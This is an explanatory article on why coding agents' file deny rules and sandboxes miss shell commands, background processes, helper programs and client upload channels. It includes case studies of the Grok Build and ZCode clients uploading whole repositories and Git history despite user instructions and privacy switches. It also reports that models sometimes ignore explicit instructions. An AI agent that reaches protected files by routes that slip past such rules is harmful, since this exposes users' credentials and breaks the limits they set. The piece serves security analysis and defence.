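# When a coding agent's file permissions do not bind its background processes

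## How a coding agent reaches files and where its permission rules apply

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads and edits files and runs commands to do software work. A developer opens one in a project folder and types a request, such as to repair a failing login test. The agent searches the code, changes it, runs the tests and tries again until they pass. Well-known coding agents include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Cursor, and such agents have millions of users. Several of them let the user put chosen files off limits. An agent can reach files in more than one way, and how much protection this setting gives depends on which way the agent uses.

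Suppose a project folder contains a file called secrets.env, which holds a database password and the key to a paid web service. Developers often keep such values in a separate file that their programs load at startup. The user does not want the password to reach the agent's vendor, so they have set a rule that forbids the agent to read secrets.env.

### From the model to the file

The language model takes in text and produces text. It usually runs on the vendor's computers and cannot open a file on the user's machine. It receives a list of tools along with the user's request, and when it needs a file it produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and what to use it on. The client, which is the vendor's software on the user's machine, carries out the request and connects the model to files, commands and the network. Engineers often call the client the harness. In Anthropic's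 glossary, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

Suppose the model requests secrets.env and no rule blocks the request. The client checks the tool call against the user's permission settings and, if they require it, asks the user. It then asks the operating system to open the file. The operating system confirms that the user account running the client may read the file and returns the contents. The client adds them to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model, which produces its next tool call. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a session can run through hundreds of such rounds.

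When the model runs in the cloud, the files the agent reads leave the machine. Anthropic says that the files Claude Code reads go to Anthropic, or to whichever provider the user has configured, no matter how tightly the user has isolated the program. The model channel is the traffic that carries the conversation, including the files the agent has read.

The operating system's own check rarely refuses the client anything, because the client runs under the developer's account. Wiesen, an OpenAI engineer, writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex by default can do everything the user can do. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, compare this with running a program at ring 0, the processor's most privileged level. The client is set up this way because an agent that installs packages, runs tests and starts a local database needs much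 the same access as the developer who would otherwise do those things. When one program starts another, the second is called its child process and normally runs under the same account. A test runner that the agent starts can therefore open any file the developer can open.

### Rules and approval prompts

Since the operating system will not block the agent, the client has to. A permission rule is a setting that makes the client allow, refuse or ask about a kind of action. According to Anthropic's documentation, an allow rule in Claude Code lets a tool call run without asking the user, an ask rule makes the client ask the user first, and a deny rule refuses the call. The client checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. Users have to write the rules themselves because Claude Code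 comes with no file restrictions configured, as the University of Vermont warns its staff and students in *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*.

An approval prompt shows the action the model has requested, such as the text of a command. The user can approve it once, refuse it or, in many cases, approve it and stop future prompts of the same kind. Zhong and colleagues see two weaknesses in these prompts. Frequent prompts wear people down, so many approve everything unread or turn the prompts off. Users may also be able to tell little about a command's effects from its text. In their example, an agent builds a project that depends on a malicious package. The user approves an ordinary build command, and during the build the package's script reads the user's private login key.

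### Four ways out for secrets.env

The deny rule on secrets.env works when the model calls the file-reading tool. The client implements that tool itself, so it can identify the requested file and refuse to open it, and nothing from secrets.env enters the model channel. If the model requests a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another file, Claude Code checks both the link and its target and refuses if either matches a deny rule. Docker's coding agent also works out a file's real location before deciding whether to allow access.

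Shell commands are harder to check because the client has to judge a line of text rather than a file. Claude Code searches that text for common commands that print or edit files, and applies the deny rule to the files they name. Anthropic says the rule does not cover a command that searches a whole folder without naming the files in it, or a script that opens files itself.

The agent can expose a protected file without anyone trying to evade the rules. For example, it may run the project's tests with a command that names the test runner but not secrets.env. The tests load the file to connect to the database, the connection fails, and the error message includes the password. The client then sends the output to the model as the result of the command. Docker's *Ignoring files*, which also uses secrets.env as its example, warns that the ignore list governs the file tools but "is not a sandbox",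 because the agent can still reach the file through the shell. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and in 77 of them a shell command bypassed a policy that covered only the built-in tools.

A development server that the agent starts may stay up for hours after the tool call has finished. It is then a background process, meaning work on the user's machine that runs outside the tool call being checked, whether the model, a command or the client itself started it. The client checked the command only once, at the start, but the server can open secrets.env at any later time and copy the password into a log that the agent reads the next day, or send it to another computer without using the model channel. Lecture slides from UT Austin make the general point that allow, ask and deny rules do not constrain what a shell subprocess does once it is running.

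The client also starts some programs itself. These include language servers, which analyse source code so that an editor or agent can look up definitions and errors; hooks, which are small scripts that run at set moments in a session; and local tool servers, which give the model extra abilities. According to Anthropic, all of these run with the user's full access in Claude Code. A deny rule can stop the model from calling a server's tool, but it does not cover the files that the server opens. If a language server quotes a line of secrets.env in an error report, the line can reach the model as tool output. A program with its own network connection could also send the file elsewhere directly.

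Finally, the client can itself send files or session records to the vendor's storage through a separate upload channel. The user may want this. For example, Anthropic describes cloud sessions, started by the user, for which Claude Code bundles and uploads the local repository. But the model takes no part in such an upload and makes no tool call, so a permission check triggered by tool calls never runs. The vendor could make the upload code apply the user's deny rules, but nothing outside the client forces it to. In July 2026, an independent researcher, cereblab, showed in *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* that xAI's coding agent had uploaded a whole repository this way, including a file the agent had been told not to open.

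### Instructions, client rules and operating-system limits

A user who wants to protect secrets.env can tell the model not to read it, set a deny rule in the client, or have the operating system block access to it. These three methods are easy to confuse because each may look like a line in a settings or project file.

An instruction is text that the model reads, in the prompt or in a file of project guidance, and it can change what the model requests. Anthropic says that instructions shape what Claude tries to do but do not change what Claude Code allows. In 56 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the model failed to follow an explicit instruction. In 28 of these, the client had dropped the instruction from the model's working text when it condensed a long session, so a model better at following instructions would not fix the problem. Li and colleagues judge that rules written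 in the prompt meet none of the conditions for a reference monitor, which is a security check that is always invoked, cannot be tampered with and is small enough to verify.

A deny rule is stronger, because the client's code applies it regardless of the model's input or reasoning. But as the test suite showed, the rule covers only requests that pass through the client in a form the client recognises.

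An operating-system sandbox limits which files and network connections a process and its children can use. The operating system applies the file limits when a process tries to open a file, so the wording of the command no longer matters. In Wiesen's account of Codex on Windows, his team's first prototype restricted network traffic by changing settings that programs normally consult. He calls that protection "advisory" because a program could ignore the settings and connect anyway. The later design runs commands under a separate Windows account and has the Windows firewall block that account.

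Even an enforced limit protects only what it has been configured to protect. In its default mode, Codex can read files almost anywhere on the machine; the sandbox restricts where it can write and whether it can use the network. To shield secrets.env, the user has to add a profile that makes the file unreadable, as OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes. In Claude Code, the sandbox is off until the user turns it on. Once it is on, the client adds the paths in the user's deny rules to the sandbox's own list, as Anthropic explains, so one rule covers both the file-reading tool and the shell. The table shows what that combination covers in a client built like Claude Code.

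| Route for secrets.env | Deny rule, applied by the client | Sandbox around shell commands, with the same rule |
|---|---|---|
| File-reading tool, then the model channel | Refuses the read | No effect: the tool runs outside the sandbox |
| Shell command, or a job it leaves running | Refuses only commands that visibly name the file | Blocks the read, for the command and its children |
| Helper program that the client starts | No effect on the helper's own reads | No effect: the helper runs outside the sandbox |
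| The client's own upload channel | No effect unless the uploading code consults the rule | No effect: the client runs outside the sandbox |

Running the entire client inside a container or virtual machine also confines its helper programs. Uploads are harder to block. A coding agent with a cloud model has to reach its vendor to work, and a list of permitted network addresses cannot separate conversation from upload when both go to the same address, as they did in cereblab's capture of Grok Build. Keeping secrets.env out of the container is safer, provided that no other copy of the password goes in.

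### Older copies in Git

The project's version history may well contain another copy of the file. Most software projects use Git, a program that records successive versions of a project's files as commits and keeps them all in a repository. If a developer committed secrets.env in March and deleted it in April, the file is gone from the project folder, but anyone with the full repository can still recover the March version. Adding the file to Git's ignore list afterward does not help, because the list only keeps Git from picking up files it does not yet track.

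A deny rule that names secrets.env refers to a path in the project folder. Git stores old copies of the file in a hidden database, under names computed from their contents. A container without secrets.env but with the Git database still holds the password. So does a git bundle, a single file that contains a repository's tracked files and their history. Grok Build uploaded a git bundle.

### Collection, retention and training

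Vendors also offer privacy settings, which users can mistake for controls on what leaves the machine. A deny rule partly controls collection, the vendor's receipt of the data. Most privacy settings apply after collection, to retention (how long the vendor keeps the data) or training (its use to improve a model).

Under Anthropic's data policy for Claude Code, users on consumer plans can choose whether Anthropic may train on their sessions. Anthropic keeps the data for five years if they agree and for 30 days if they decline. It does not train on business customers' data unless they opt in, and it keeps that data for 30 days by default. Some organisations can arrange zero retention, but Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, unless Anthropic expressly authorises it. Under all these arrangements, the client sends the model whatever files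 the agent reads.

The gap between the settings was even wider in Grok Build. cereblab found that turning off the use of data for training did not stop the repository upload, and that a privacy command xAI added later controlled retention but did not block what the client sent. SpaceXAI, as Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) calls the company, promised to delete the data it had received. But a password can be compromised once it is collected, so developers whose repositories held keys or passwords might still have to replace them.

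## The Grok Build case: a repository uploaded despite an instruction not to read it

Grok Build is a terminal coding agent made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. xAI launched it as an early beta on 25 May 2026, according to *Grok Build CLI Repository Uploads, What the Wire Capture Proved*, an analysis of the case by the security vendor Penligent. On 12 July, cereblab published a study of the network traffic of version 0.2.93. By 15 July, xAI had switched off the upload the study described, promised to delete the data and released the agent's source code. Outsiders can check much of the study because the researcher published a digital fingerprint of the program, the sizes and response codes of the requests, steps for repeating the tests and a list of what remained unproved.

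### Reading the client's encrypted traffic

The client encrypts what it sends, so an observer on the network can see how much data leaves and where it goes but cannot read it. cereblab used an intercepting proxy, a program that receives the client's messages, decrypts and records them, then re-encrypts them and passes them on. This works only if the client accepts the proxy's certificate as proof that it has reached xAI. Some programs accept only their vendor's certificate, but Grok Build accepted the proxy's once the researcher had set the Mac to trust it.

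The test repositories contained canary files, planted with unique markers. A marker in a captured request shows that the file's contents left the machine, whatever the request was for. All the traffic came from the researcher's own computer and consumer account, and the planted passwords were fake.

Grok Build sent file contents through both the model channel and the upload channel, which used different addresses on the same xAI host. Inside the program, cereblab found the name of a Google Cloud storage bucket, grok-code-session-traces, and file names from a component called xai-data-collector. Penligent infers from this evidence that xAI built the upload deliberately and that it was not a side effect of the model channel.

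In one test, Grok Build read a file of fake credentials, and the key and password appeared unmasked in a 48-kilobyte request on the model channel. The fake values contained readable words, however, so a filter that looks for the random-looking strings of real keys might have missed them. cereblab also found the credentials in an archive of session records waiting on the Mac's disk for upload. The researcher reports that the server accepted the archive, but the preserved copy comes from the disk, not the network.

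In a control run, cereblab planted another file and told the agent to reply OK without reading anything. The file's marker did not appear in any request on the model channel. But cereblab could not unpack the repository data on the upload channel to look for the marker there, and so limited the finding to the model channel. On its own, the control run does not show whether the instruction kept the file on the machine.

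### A bundle containing the unread file

For the decisive run, cereblab switched to a paid account, because the free one had run out of model use, and planted a canary in a real software project. cereblab told the agent to reply with the single word OK and not to read or open any files. Grok Build still sent a 152-kilobyte request on the upload channel, and xAI's server returned a success code. The request contained a Git bundle, which the researcher saved and cloned with ordinary Git, recovering 47 files and four commits of history. The canary was among the files, with its marker intact.

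The researcher repeated the test on a second, unrelated project and got the same result. That bundle was only about 32 kilobytes, and the researcher recovered the second project's canary from it.

Penligent explains that a cloned canary proves more than a large transfer, which might consist of logs or cached data. An archive on the disk might never leave the machine, and a list of file names or hashes (short codes computed from a file's contents) would not let anyone rebuild the files. Here the canary's contents came from a request that the server had accepted.

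An earlier run on the first project had hit a usage limit before the client uploaded any file contents, but it left a list of files the client had prepared for upload. The list included the canary, and a second file listed the prepared files' addresses in the Google storage area. cereblab describes this project as having 298 files, compared with 47 in the later bundle. Git bundles leave out files that Git does not track, such as downloaded packages, which could account for the difference, but cereblab does not explain it.

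Nothing in the study suggests that the model disobeyed. The client packed and sent the repository on its own. Penligent attributes the marker's absence from the model channel to this run, whereas cereblab reports it from the control run, which used a different file. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the model opening the canary would not explain why the client sent the whole project and its history.

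### An instruction is not a deny rule

News reports often say, accurately, that Grok Build uploaded a file it had been told not to open. cereblab gave that instruction in the prompt, and the write-up describes no run in which the user had set a deny rule on the canary. Readers can easily misread the news summary as saying that the agent bypassed a permission setting.

In such a run, the tester would first have the model request the file and confirm that the client refuses, which shows that the rule is active. The tester would then capture the bundle, clone it and look for the file. Finding it there would show that the rule had blocked the agent's read but had not kept the file out of the upload.

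That outcome is likely because the upload involves no tool call. Even if the upload code checked the deny rules, the client could not leave one denied file out of a git bundle without rewriting the project's history or sending the project in some other form. The bundles that cereblab captured could be cloned with their full history. This is still an inference from the design, though, because the instruction test did not measure whether deny rules affect the upload.

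### Five gigabytes that the model never read

Both bundles were small, so they did not show whether the client would send a large project too. cereblab filled a repository with about 12 GB of random data and opened it in Grok Build on a free account. By the time the researcher stopped the capture, the upload channel had carried 5.10 GiB, nearly all of it in 73 pieces of about 75 MB each. That was about 27,800 times the 192 KB that the model channel had carried in five requests, so the model could not have received all that data through its own channel.

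xAI's server accepted every piece. It began to refuse the model requests partway through, because the account had used up its free allowance, but the uploads carried on. Of the accepted storage requests, 76 came at or after the point where the server first answered that the account was making too many model requests. The client was sending the repository to xAI at a time when the model could no longer do any work on it.

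The researcher stopped the capture while another piece was still uploading, so the run proves that at least 5.10 GiB reached the server. Penligent warns against claiming that xAI stored a complete 12 GB repository, since nobody saw the transfer finish or knows how long xAI kept what arrived.

Grok Build also uploaded repositories of 64 MB, 600 MB and 3 GB, using methods that varied with size, but cereblab did not keep the logs of those runs. The 64 MB repository produced a 48 MB upload, which is odd because the researcher describes its contents as incompressible. This discrepancy does not affect the claim about gigabyte uploads, which rests on the log of the 12 GB run.

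### Why the first measurement missed the upload

cereblab at first reached the opposite conclusion: that the large uploads failed and that the client then deleted them from the disk. The researcher had used a monitoring tool that counts the network traffic of a single process, and it had shown less than 1 MB leaving the machine. The researcher later retracted the conclusion and explained what had gone wrong.

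Grok Build handed its uploads to a separate process, an upload coordinator, so the upload traffic did not count toward the process the researcher was watching. For the 3 GB repository, the client also bypassed xAI's own host and sent the pieces straight to Google through presigned addresses, which are web addresses that include temporary permission to write to storage. A monitor that watched only xAI's host would have missed this traffic too.

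The client queues snapshots of the repository on disk before uploading them. It removes them both when an upload succeeds and when it gives up on one, so their disappearance does not prove that they were sent. cereblab also withdrew that inference, which had appeared in an early draft, and relied on captured requests in the final version.

The monitor on the main process failed for much the same reason a deny rule on tool calls fails. Each covers only one path data can take, and the upload used a different one. To find out whether an agent leaks files, someone has to monitor all traffic leaving the machine or container, including traffic from processes they did not start and to companies they did not expect.

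The proxy can also miss uploads, because cereblab directed Grok Build to it through a setting that programs normally follow but can ignore. Wiesen found the same weakness in his team's first sandbox for Codex. A marker in the proxy's log proves that a file left the machine, but an empty log is weaker evidence that none did, unless the tester already knows that the client sends its uploads through the proxy.

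### What the captures left open

cereblab does not claim that xAI trained models on the code, and the captures could not have shown it, because they end at xAI's server. They also cannot show whether anyone at the company looked at the repositories. The large upload came from a free account and the bundles from a paid consumer account, all on one Mac. The study did not cover every type of account or every configuration, and it includes no test of an enterprise customer whose contract forbids xAI to keep data.

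The researcher found no description of the upload in the installation script or the quick-start guide, but did not search all of xAI's documentation. xAI's marketing, quoted in TNW's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud*, claimed that "nothing from your codebase" went to the company's servers during a session. That could hardly have been true of any agent that uses a cloud model, even one without an upload channel.

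The Hacker News (2026) states that a file on Git's ignore list stayed out of the bundle if nobody had ever committed it. cereblab did not test this and makes no claim about it. The statement is probably right, since a bundle consists of commits and such a file is in none of them. An ignored file could still leave the machine if the agent read it during a task, because its contents would go to the model and could also enter the session records.

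### A second user's logs

A user called wetlink, commenting under cereblab's write-up, confirmed the behaviour on another Mac with an identical copy of version 0.2.93. The client's log on that Mac contained 339 entries for repository uploads across four repositories. In one session the "repository" was the user's entire home directory, which holds their documents and settings.

Each log entry records that the client queued a snapshot for upload. This is weaker evidence than a captured request because, as the emptied queue showed, a queued snapshot may not reach the server. Still, the log makes it very unlikely that the uploads were limited to one researcher's machine. It also shows that the client made snapshots before and after the agent's turns, so a long session could generate many.

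One user's report raises doubt about how far the git-bundle findings extend. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) quotes the user, who ran Grok Build in a home directory and reported that it uploaded login keys, a password database, photos and videos. Few people keep such things in Git. The snapshots in wetlink's log were general-purpose archives, which can hold any file, so the client may have packed some folders whether or not Git tracked their contents. But the user's account does not include a network capture, and wetlink's log does not list the archives' contents. Penligent rightly insists that a claim about someone's whole disk needs its own evidence.

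### Which switches worked

wetlink also tested the settings that might stop the uploads, and found that Grok Build had separate controls for the repository snapshots and the session records. A setting in the local configuration file that disables codebase upload stopped the snapshots. It held even when wetlink used another setting to force uploads on. According to the client's log, it skipped the upload and placed nothing in the queue.

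At first, wetlink reported that two settings in the configuration file had no effect on the session records and gave users false confidence. Later the same day, wetlink withdrew this because the test machine had also had environment variables set. These are settings that a program inherits from the session that starts it, and in Grok Build they override the configuration file. Without these variables, the two settings worked. The corrected order of precedence was environment variables first, then the configuration file, then the instructions from xAI's server.

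wetlink published a script that repeats the checks after each update, since Grok Build updates itself and a new version might treat the settings differently. The script reports a failure if it observes nothing at all, so a test that never ran cannot pass as a success. That is a sensible precaution in a case where two careful people had each published a wrong result because of something outside their view.

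| Control | What it governs | Effect on the repository upload | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Improve the model" switch | Use of data for training | None; the client still sent the bundle | cereblab's network capture |
| /privacy command | Retention of coding data | None shown | cereblab's network test, after publication |
| Local setting that disables codebase upload | Repository snapshots | Stopped it | wetlink's client logs |
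| Local telemetry and trace-upload settings | Session records | None reported; these are a separate upload | wetlink's client logs |
| Setting sent by xAI's server | Repository snapshots and session records | Stopped it | cereblab's repeat captures |

Hyrax (2026) writes that the /privacy command governs training, Appwrite that it turns off the sharing of coding data, and cereblab that it governs only retention. cereblab's finding comes from a network test, which is stronger evidence than the command's name or description. But xAI had switched off repository uploads by the time of cereblab's 14 July report. If they were already off during the test, it could not show whether /privacy would have stopped one.

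### The switch-off

The uploads stopped the day after publication. The Hacker News reports that on 13 July cereblab ran the same version six more times and captured no storage requests. This is good evidence that the uploads had stopped, because the same version had earlier sent them through the same proxy. The settings that xAI's server sent to the client now disabled both codebase and trace uploads, and a developer, Peter Dedene, received the same setting on his own account. Since the client had not changed, xAI must have made the change on its side.

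A remote switch protects users without waiting for them to install an update, but it leaves xAI to decide whether the program uploads their files. The Hacker News cites a separate analysis of version 0.2.99, which found that the upload code was still present and that only the server's setting kept it off. xAI had turned uploads off quietly and could have turned them back on the same way. Penligent concludes that security teams cannot tell from the version number how the program handles their files, because the same version can behave differently from one day to the next.

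xAI did not explain the change through its usual channels. On 13 July its public changelog had reached version 0.2.98 and did not mention the uploads or the new setting, according to Penligent. The company answered on X instead. It said that it never stored code or session traces from enterprise teams with zero data retention. Consumers, it said, could use /privacy to turn retention off and delete data that the client had already synced. Neither statement was about what left the machine.

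### Were users' choices respected?

When xAI released the source code, it also issued a fuller statement, which is reproduced in Slashdot's *'Grok Build' Coding Tool Open Sourced This Week*. xAI said that users had always been able to disable data upload, and that "when data upload was disabled, this choice was respected." It acknowledged that retention had been on by default for everyone without zero data retention, and said it had changed that on 12 July.

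Some evidence supports this claim. In wetlink's tests, local settings in version 0.2.93 stopped the uploads, and the two for session records appeared in a configuration guide that came with the program. The /privacy command is unlikely to be the choice that users had always had, because cereblab and TNW both say xAI added it after the findings came out.

The claim leaves out the choice users were most likely to make, which was to turn off "Improve the model". That switch was off when cereblab captured the bundle. xAI can reply that the switch concerns training and that nobody has shown that xAI trained on the code. But a user who turned it off to keep code private had no reason to suspect that a configuration file held a second control, for an upload that the setup materials did not mention. Even cereblab, who was looking for a way to stop the upload, did not find one in the original tests.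 So xAI may have respected every choice made through the second control while most users did not know it existed.

Musk explained the collection in a post on X, saying that retaining some data helps the company debug problems. Gergely rejects this in *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*. He argues that neither Git history nor password files help with debugging, and that the client took far more than "some amount of data". He points to Cursor, the coding agent that SpaceX has acquired, which indexes a project on the user's machine and sends the server only numerical representations of the code. He concludes that the company already owned a design that did not require keeping customers' source code.

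The comparison with Cursor is strong if the aim was to help the agent search a project, but weaker if the aim was debugging. Snapshots from before and after each turn would let an engineer reconstruct what the agent had changed and why it failed. They would also be useful for training, and no one can tell from their contents which purpose xAI had in mind. Gergely himself ends by guessing that a few engineers had wanted to make debugging easier. Even so, debugging is no reason to collect snapshots by default from people who had not reported a fault.

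The captures do not fully support some of his other charges. He writes that Grok Build uploaded every file it could find in the local folder, but the bundles contained tracked files and history. He also calls the transmitted password files unencrypted, but the connection was encrypted, which is why cereblab needed a proxy to read it. The problem was that xAI received the passwords in readable form.

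### What the released source can settle

xAI published the code of Grok Build on 15 July under an open-source licence. Willison, a software developer, examined it within hours and counted 844,530 lines. He found remnants of the uploader, including code for sending files to Google's storage. The function that had uploaded session records now returned a fixed error. A fixed error is a firmer barrier than a remote switch, because xAI would have to change the program to get round it. For the rest of the upload code, Willison says only that it seems to have been disabled.

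He does not discuss whether the uploader consulted the user's permission rules. The released code could not settle that for version 0.2.93 either, because xAI published it as a single commit, without the earlier versions, and after it had begun to disable the uploads. A permission check could have been added or removed before the July release, so its presence or absence there would not show whether version 0.2.93 had one. A captured run of that version with a deny rule in place would be more convincing than any reading of the later source.

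Errors in the release also made the code harder for outsiders to check in the first days, though they don't directly concern the uploads. Gergely quotes an engineer, Elliot Arledge, who at first could not compile the project's tests because of more than 190 errors. After repairs, 24,663 tests passed and 28 failed.

Publishing the client's code still brought some lasting benefits. Appwrite notes that outsiders can now verify the client's privacy controls more easily. xAI's GitHub page still listed the project as public in September, with an update on the 10th. Users can also compile the client themselves and connect it to a model on their own computers, so they don't need to send xAI anything. For those who install xAI's ready-made version, the public code shows what they are running only if xAI built that version from it.

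### An unverified deletion

On 13 July, Musk promised that all user data uploaded before then would be "completely and utterly deleted". In an update dated 14 July, cereblab listed the deletion as not yet confirmed complete. On 15 July, xAI issued a statement that referred to "all retained data deleted" but also said the company was deleting the data, which left it unclear whether the deletion was finished. TNW reports that no independent audit has confirmed the deletion.

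The released source cannot help with this because, as Appwrite points out, the client's code runs on the user's machine and holds no record of what remains on xAI's servers. An outside auditor would need access to the storage area, its backups and any copies made for other purposes. Musk's offer to let third parties inspect a running system, which Slashdot quotes in connection with the code of the social network X, did not extend to Grok Build's stored repositories. Axios listed other things xAI had left unclear, including how many users the uploads affected, how long the company had kept the data and whether anyone had accessed it.

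The Hacker News advises anyone who used the agent before the switch-off not to wait for xAI, and to replace every password and key that the agent read or that appears in the project's files or Git history.

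## The ZCode case and tests of other coding agents

ZCode is a desktop coding agent made by Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), the Beijing company that also makes the GLM language models. On 18 September 2026, two months after xAI switched off Grok Build's uploads, the developer ferstar (2026) published evidence in *Inside ZCode* that ZCode was also packing up whole projects to send to cloud storage. He worked mainly from files on his own disk and the client's code, whereas cereblab had captured Grok Build's network traffic. As a result, ferstar could show in detail what the client had packed, but he had less direct evidence of what had reached cloud storage.

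### An archive stuck on the disk

ferstar was freeing up disk space when he noticed that ZCode's data folder had grown past 700 MB. About 300 MB of it lay in a folder for checkpoints, which are saved states of a project. There he found a 313 MB encrypted file, with a small status file beside it. According to the status file, the client had scanned a commercial project he was working on and packed 345 MB of it, leaving out downloaded packages and a few other things. The status file labelled the archive a baseline, meaning a full snapshot, and counted 564 failed attempts to upload it.

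The client's logs did not show where the archive was meant to go, so ferstar unpacked the program and read its code. He found that the client first requests permission to upload from Z.ai's server. The server replies with an identifier for the snapshot, a size limit, temporary credentials for a storage area at Alibaba Cloud and a public encryption key. The client then compresses the project into one archive, encrypts it and sends it directly to Alibaba Cloud. Alibaba's storage service notifies Z.ai when the file arrives. ferstar also found that the running program had open connections to Z.ai's server and to two Alibaba storage machines. These connections fit his reconstruction but do not show what data passed through them.

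### A key that only the server held

The client generates a new key on the user's machine for each archive and encrypts the archive with it. It then encrypts that key with the server's public key. Only the matching private key, which Z.ai keeps, can recover the archive's key. ferstar tried every private key on his machine without success, and neither he nor the client could open the archived copy of his project.

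He concludes that the design's only purpose is to let the server read the code whenever Z.ai wants. If the snapshots were meant for undoing changes or syncing between devices, he argues, the user would keep the key, as with Apple's Time Machine backups. This is a good argument against rollback as the explanation, because a client that cannot open a snapshot cannot restore a project from it without Z.ai's help. The argument is weaker against other uses, so although Z.ai could read the archives, we can't tell from the key alone why it wanted them. Any feature that analyses code in the cloud needs the server to decrypt it, and encrypting the archive for Z.ai alone also keeps Alibaba from reading the files it stores.

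### More than a git bundle

The client had saved its list of packed files, with 42,411 entries, unencrypted. Git data made up 86.6% of the total size. The cache of Git LFS, an extension that keeps large files such as images outside ordinary commits, accounted for 196.1 MB, or 56.8%, and the database of commits for another 29.6%. About 13.4% was the project's source code and documents, according to DoNews' *智谱ZCode上传全量代码库，是否合规？* (2026), a Chinese news report on ferstar's findings.

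ZCode packed the whole folder where Git keeps its data, which holds more than the commits and files in Grok Build's bundles. DoNews lists the additional contents as internal server addresses, the names of branches that a developer never shared, and records of operations that the developer had since undone. Huxiu's *程序员亲历智谱ZCode事件* (2026) adds configuration files with sensitive environment settings. Since secrets.env is a file of this kind, ZCode might have archived it even if the developer had kept it out of Git.

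Nobody outside Z.ai could decrypt the archive, so ferstar could not recover a canary file from it the way cereblab did from Grok Build's bundle. His evidence about the contents is the file list. This is good evidence because the client wrote the list while packing the archive, and the listed sizes agree with the 345 MB in the status file.

### Two switches and a locked folder

ZCode had two settings that a worried user might have turned off, but by ferstar's reading of the code, as DoNews reports it, neither stopped the client from packing or uploading repository snapshots. The switch for "optimising the experience" controlled only whether Z.ai could train on the data. The switch for "repository snapshot indexing" controlled only whether the server indexed snapshots it had already received. The client loaded its snapshot component every time it started, and the component needed only a valid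 login. The privacy policy mentioned only the text, files and code that users submit in conversation, so users could not have learned about the snapshots from it.

The component took a snapshot before each prompt and again when a task finished, up to 62 times in one session. The first snapshot came before any tool call, so a deny rule that the client checks only at tool calls could not have affected it.

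Deleting the archive did not help because the client packed the project again within half an hour. ferstar instead locked the folder so that the operating system blocks all writes to it. The client cannot upload the archive because it has nowhere to save it. Unlike the local setting that stopped Grok Build's repository uploads, the lock does not depend on the vendor's code to enforce it.

ferstar says that the lock ends the behaviour permanently, which is too strong. It works only while the client saves its archives in that folder, and an update could choose another folder or send the data without saving it first. The lock also leaves the client free to read any file and contact any server.

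### Which uploads succeeded

The 313 MB archive never left ferstar's machine. *ИИ для программистов тайно отправлял их проекты в облако* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on the case, attributes the failed uploads to a size limit. This is plausible because the server sets one at the start of each upload. On its own, this archive shows only that the client packed the project and kept trying to send it.

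ferstar next tried a small public repository, and this time the server accepted the snapshot. It covered 538 files and came to about 15 KB, as reported in Stan (2026), in *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history*. That is less than 30 bytes per file, which seems too little for ordinary source files and their history, so the snapshot may have held only recent changes. The test proves that the route worked but gives little idea of how much a typical upload carried.

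Other users also reported uploads. Novaknown's *ZCode Could Send Your Git History to Z.AI* (2026) cites the maintainer of ZCode WebUI, a community project, who found snapshot files from 12 projects on a machine running the same client version as ferstar's. The maintainer counted 10 uploads that the server had confirmed. Three file lists included stores of Git history between 21.5 and 63.9 MiB, but it is unclear whether those belonged to the confirmed uploads. Another user wrote on Z.ai's public feedback page that Alibaba's storage had accepted snapshots with the full Git folder while the indexing switch was off, which agrees with ferstar's reading of what the switch did. Stan's *Only Z.ai can open the code Z.ai uploaded* (2026) reports that a blogger, Feng Ruohang, saw at least three files go out.

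Companies complained too, including Taiyuan Chengming Technology, which makes office software. According to Huxiu's *比Grok Build、Cursor 都狠？* (2026), the company wrote to Z.ai that its own forensic work had found automatic uploads of complete archives, possibly including database passwords and cloud credentials. The company is considering legal action, which gives it a reason to describe the damage broadly. It also says that it detected an upload in the early hours of 18 September, and it questions Z.ai's claim to have fixed the problem. But Z.ai announced the fix that evening, so the upload may have happened before the fix.

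Nearly 400 developers had joined groups seeking refunds or answers by late September, according to Huxiu's *400人维权，智谱吞下苦果* (2026). Some had joined to find out whether their code had been uploaded, so the figure is not a count of confirmed uploads.

### Z.ai's explanation

Z.ai apologised on the evening of 18 September in its user community on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. It traced the uploads to a code-indexing feature that supported session recovery, version rollback and Repo Wiki, an AI-written guide to a project's code. The company said that generating a wiki page in the cloud could trigger an upload, and that the feature had been on by default after launch. It also said it destroyed the data as soon as the page was ready. Stan observes that Z.ai's explanation describes something the company had built, although Z.ai presented it as a fault it had repaired.

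The explanation accounts for the server's key, since a wiki generator in the cloud has to read the code, but not for the Git history. Git's files made up most of the archive, yet DoNews reports that Z.ai's documentation now says Repo Wiki does not read them. Rollback could explain both the Git data and the snapshots before every prompt, but not why only Z.ai can open the copy. DoNews lists the reason for including Git history among the questions that Z.ai had not answered that evening.

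### The fix and the outside checks

By 21 September Z.ai had released version 3.14.0, which removed Repo Wiki and the code that made and uploaded snapshots. It had also published the client's source code, and ferstar confirmed from this code that the uploader was gone. The published source had only two commits, and neither contained the old uploader. Antipov points out that outsiders therefore cannot use it to trace how the uploader had changed. xAI's release of Grok Build had the same gap.

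Z.ai went further than xAI in letting outsiders check its storage. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, found the storage area empty, and the security firm NSFOCUS reported that Z.ai had deleted both the area and its contents. These checks cannot show who opened the files beforehand or whether copies exist elsewhere. TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026) noted on 24 September that Z.ai had not disclosed the full audit reports or said whether anyone had accessed or decrypted the data. Taiyuan Chengming had asked for access logs as well as proof of deletion.

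Checking the source is also different from testing the program that users install. Novaknown wrote on 21 September that no independent retest had shown that the client had stopped making or sending snapshots. To retest it, someone would run prompts and finish tasks in a project with canary files while watching the checkpoints folder and the network. A clean result for version 3.14.0 would now apply to an old version, since Z.ai released version 4.0.0 on 23 November, according to Releasebot's *ZCode Updates & Release Notes*.

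### Clean runs on rival agents

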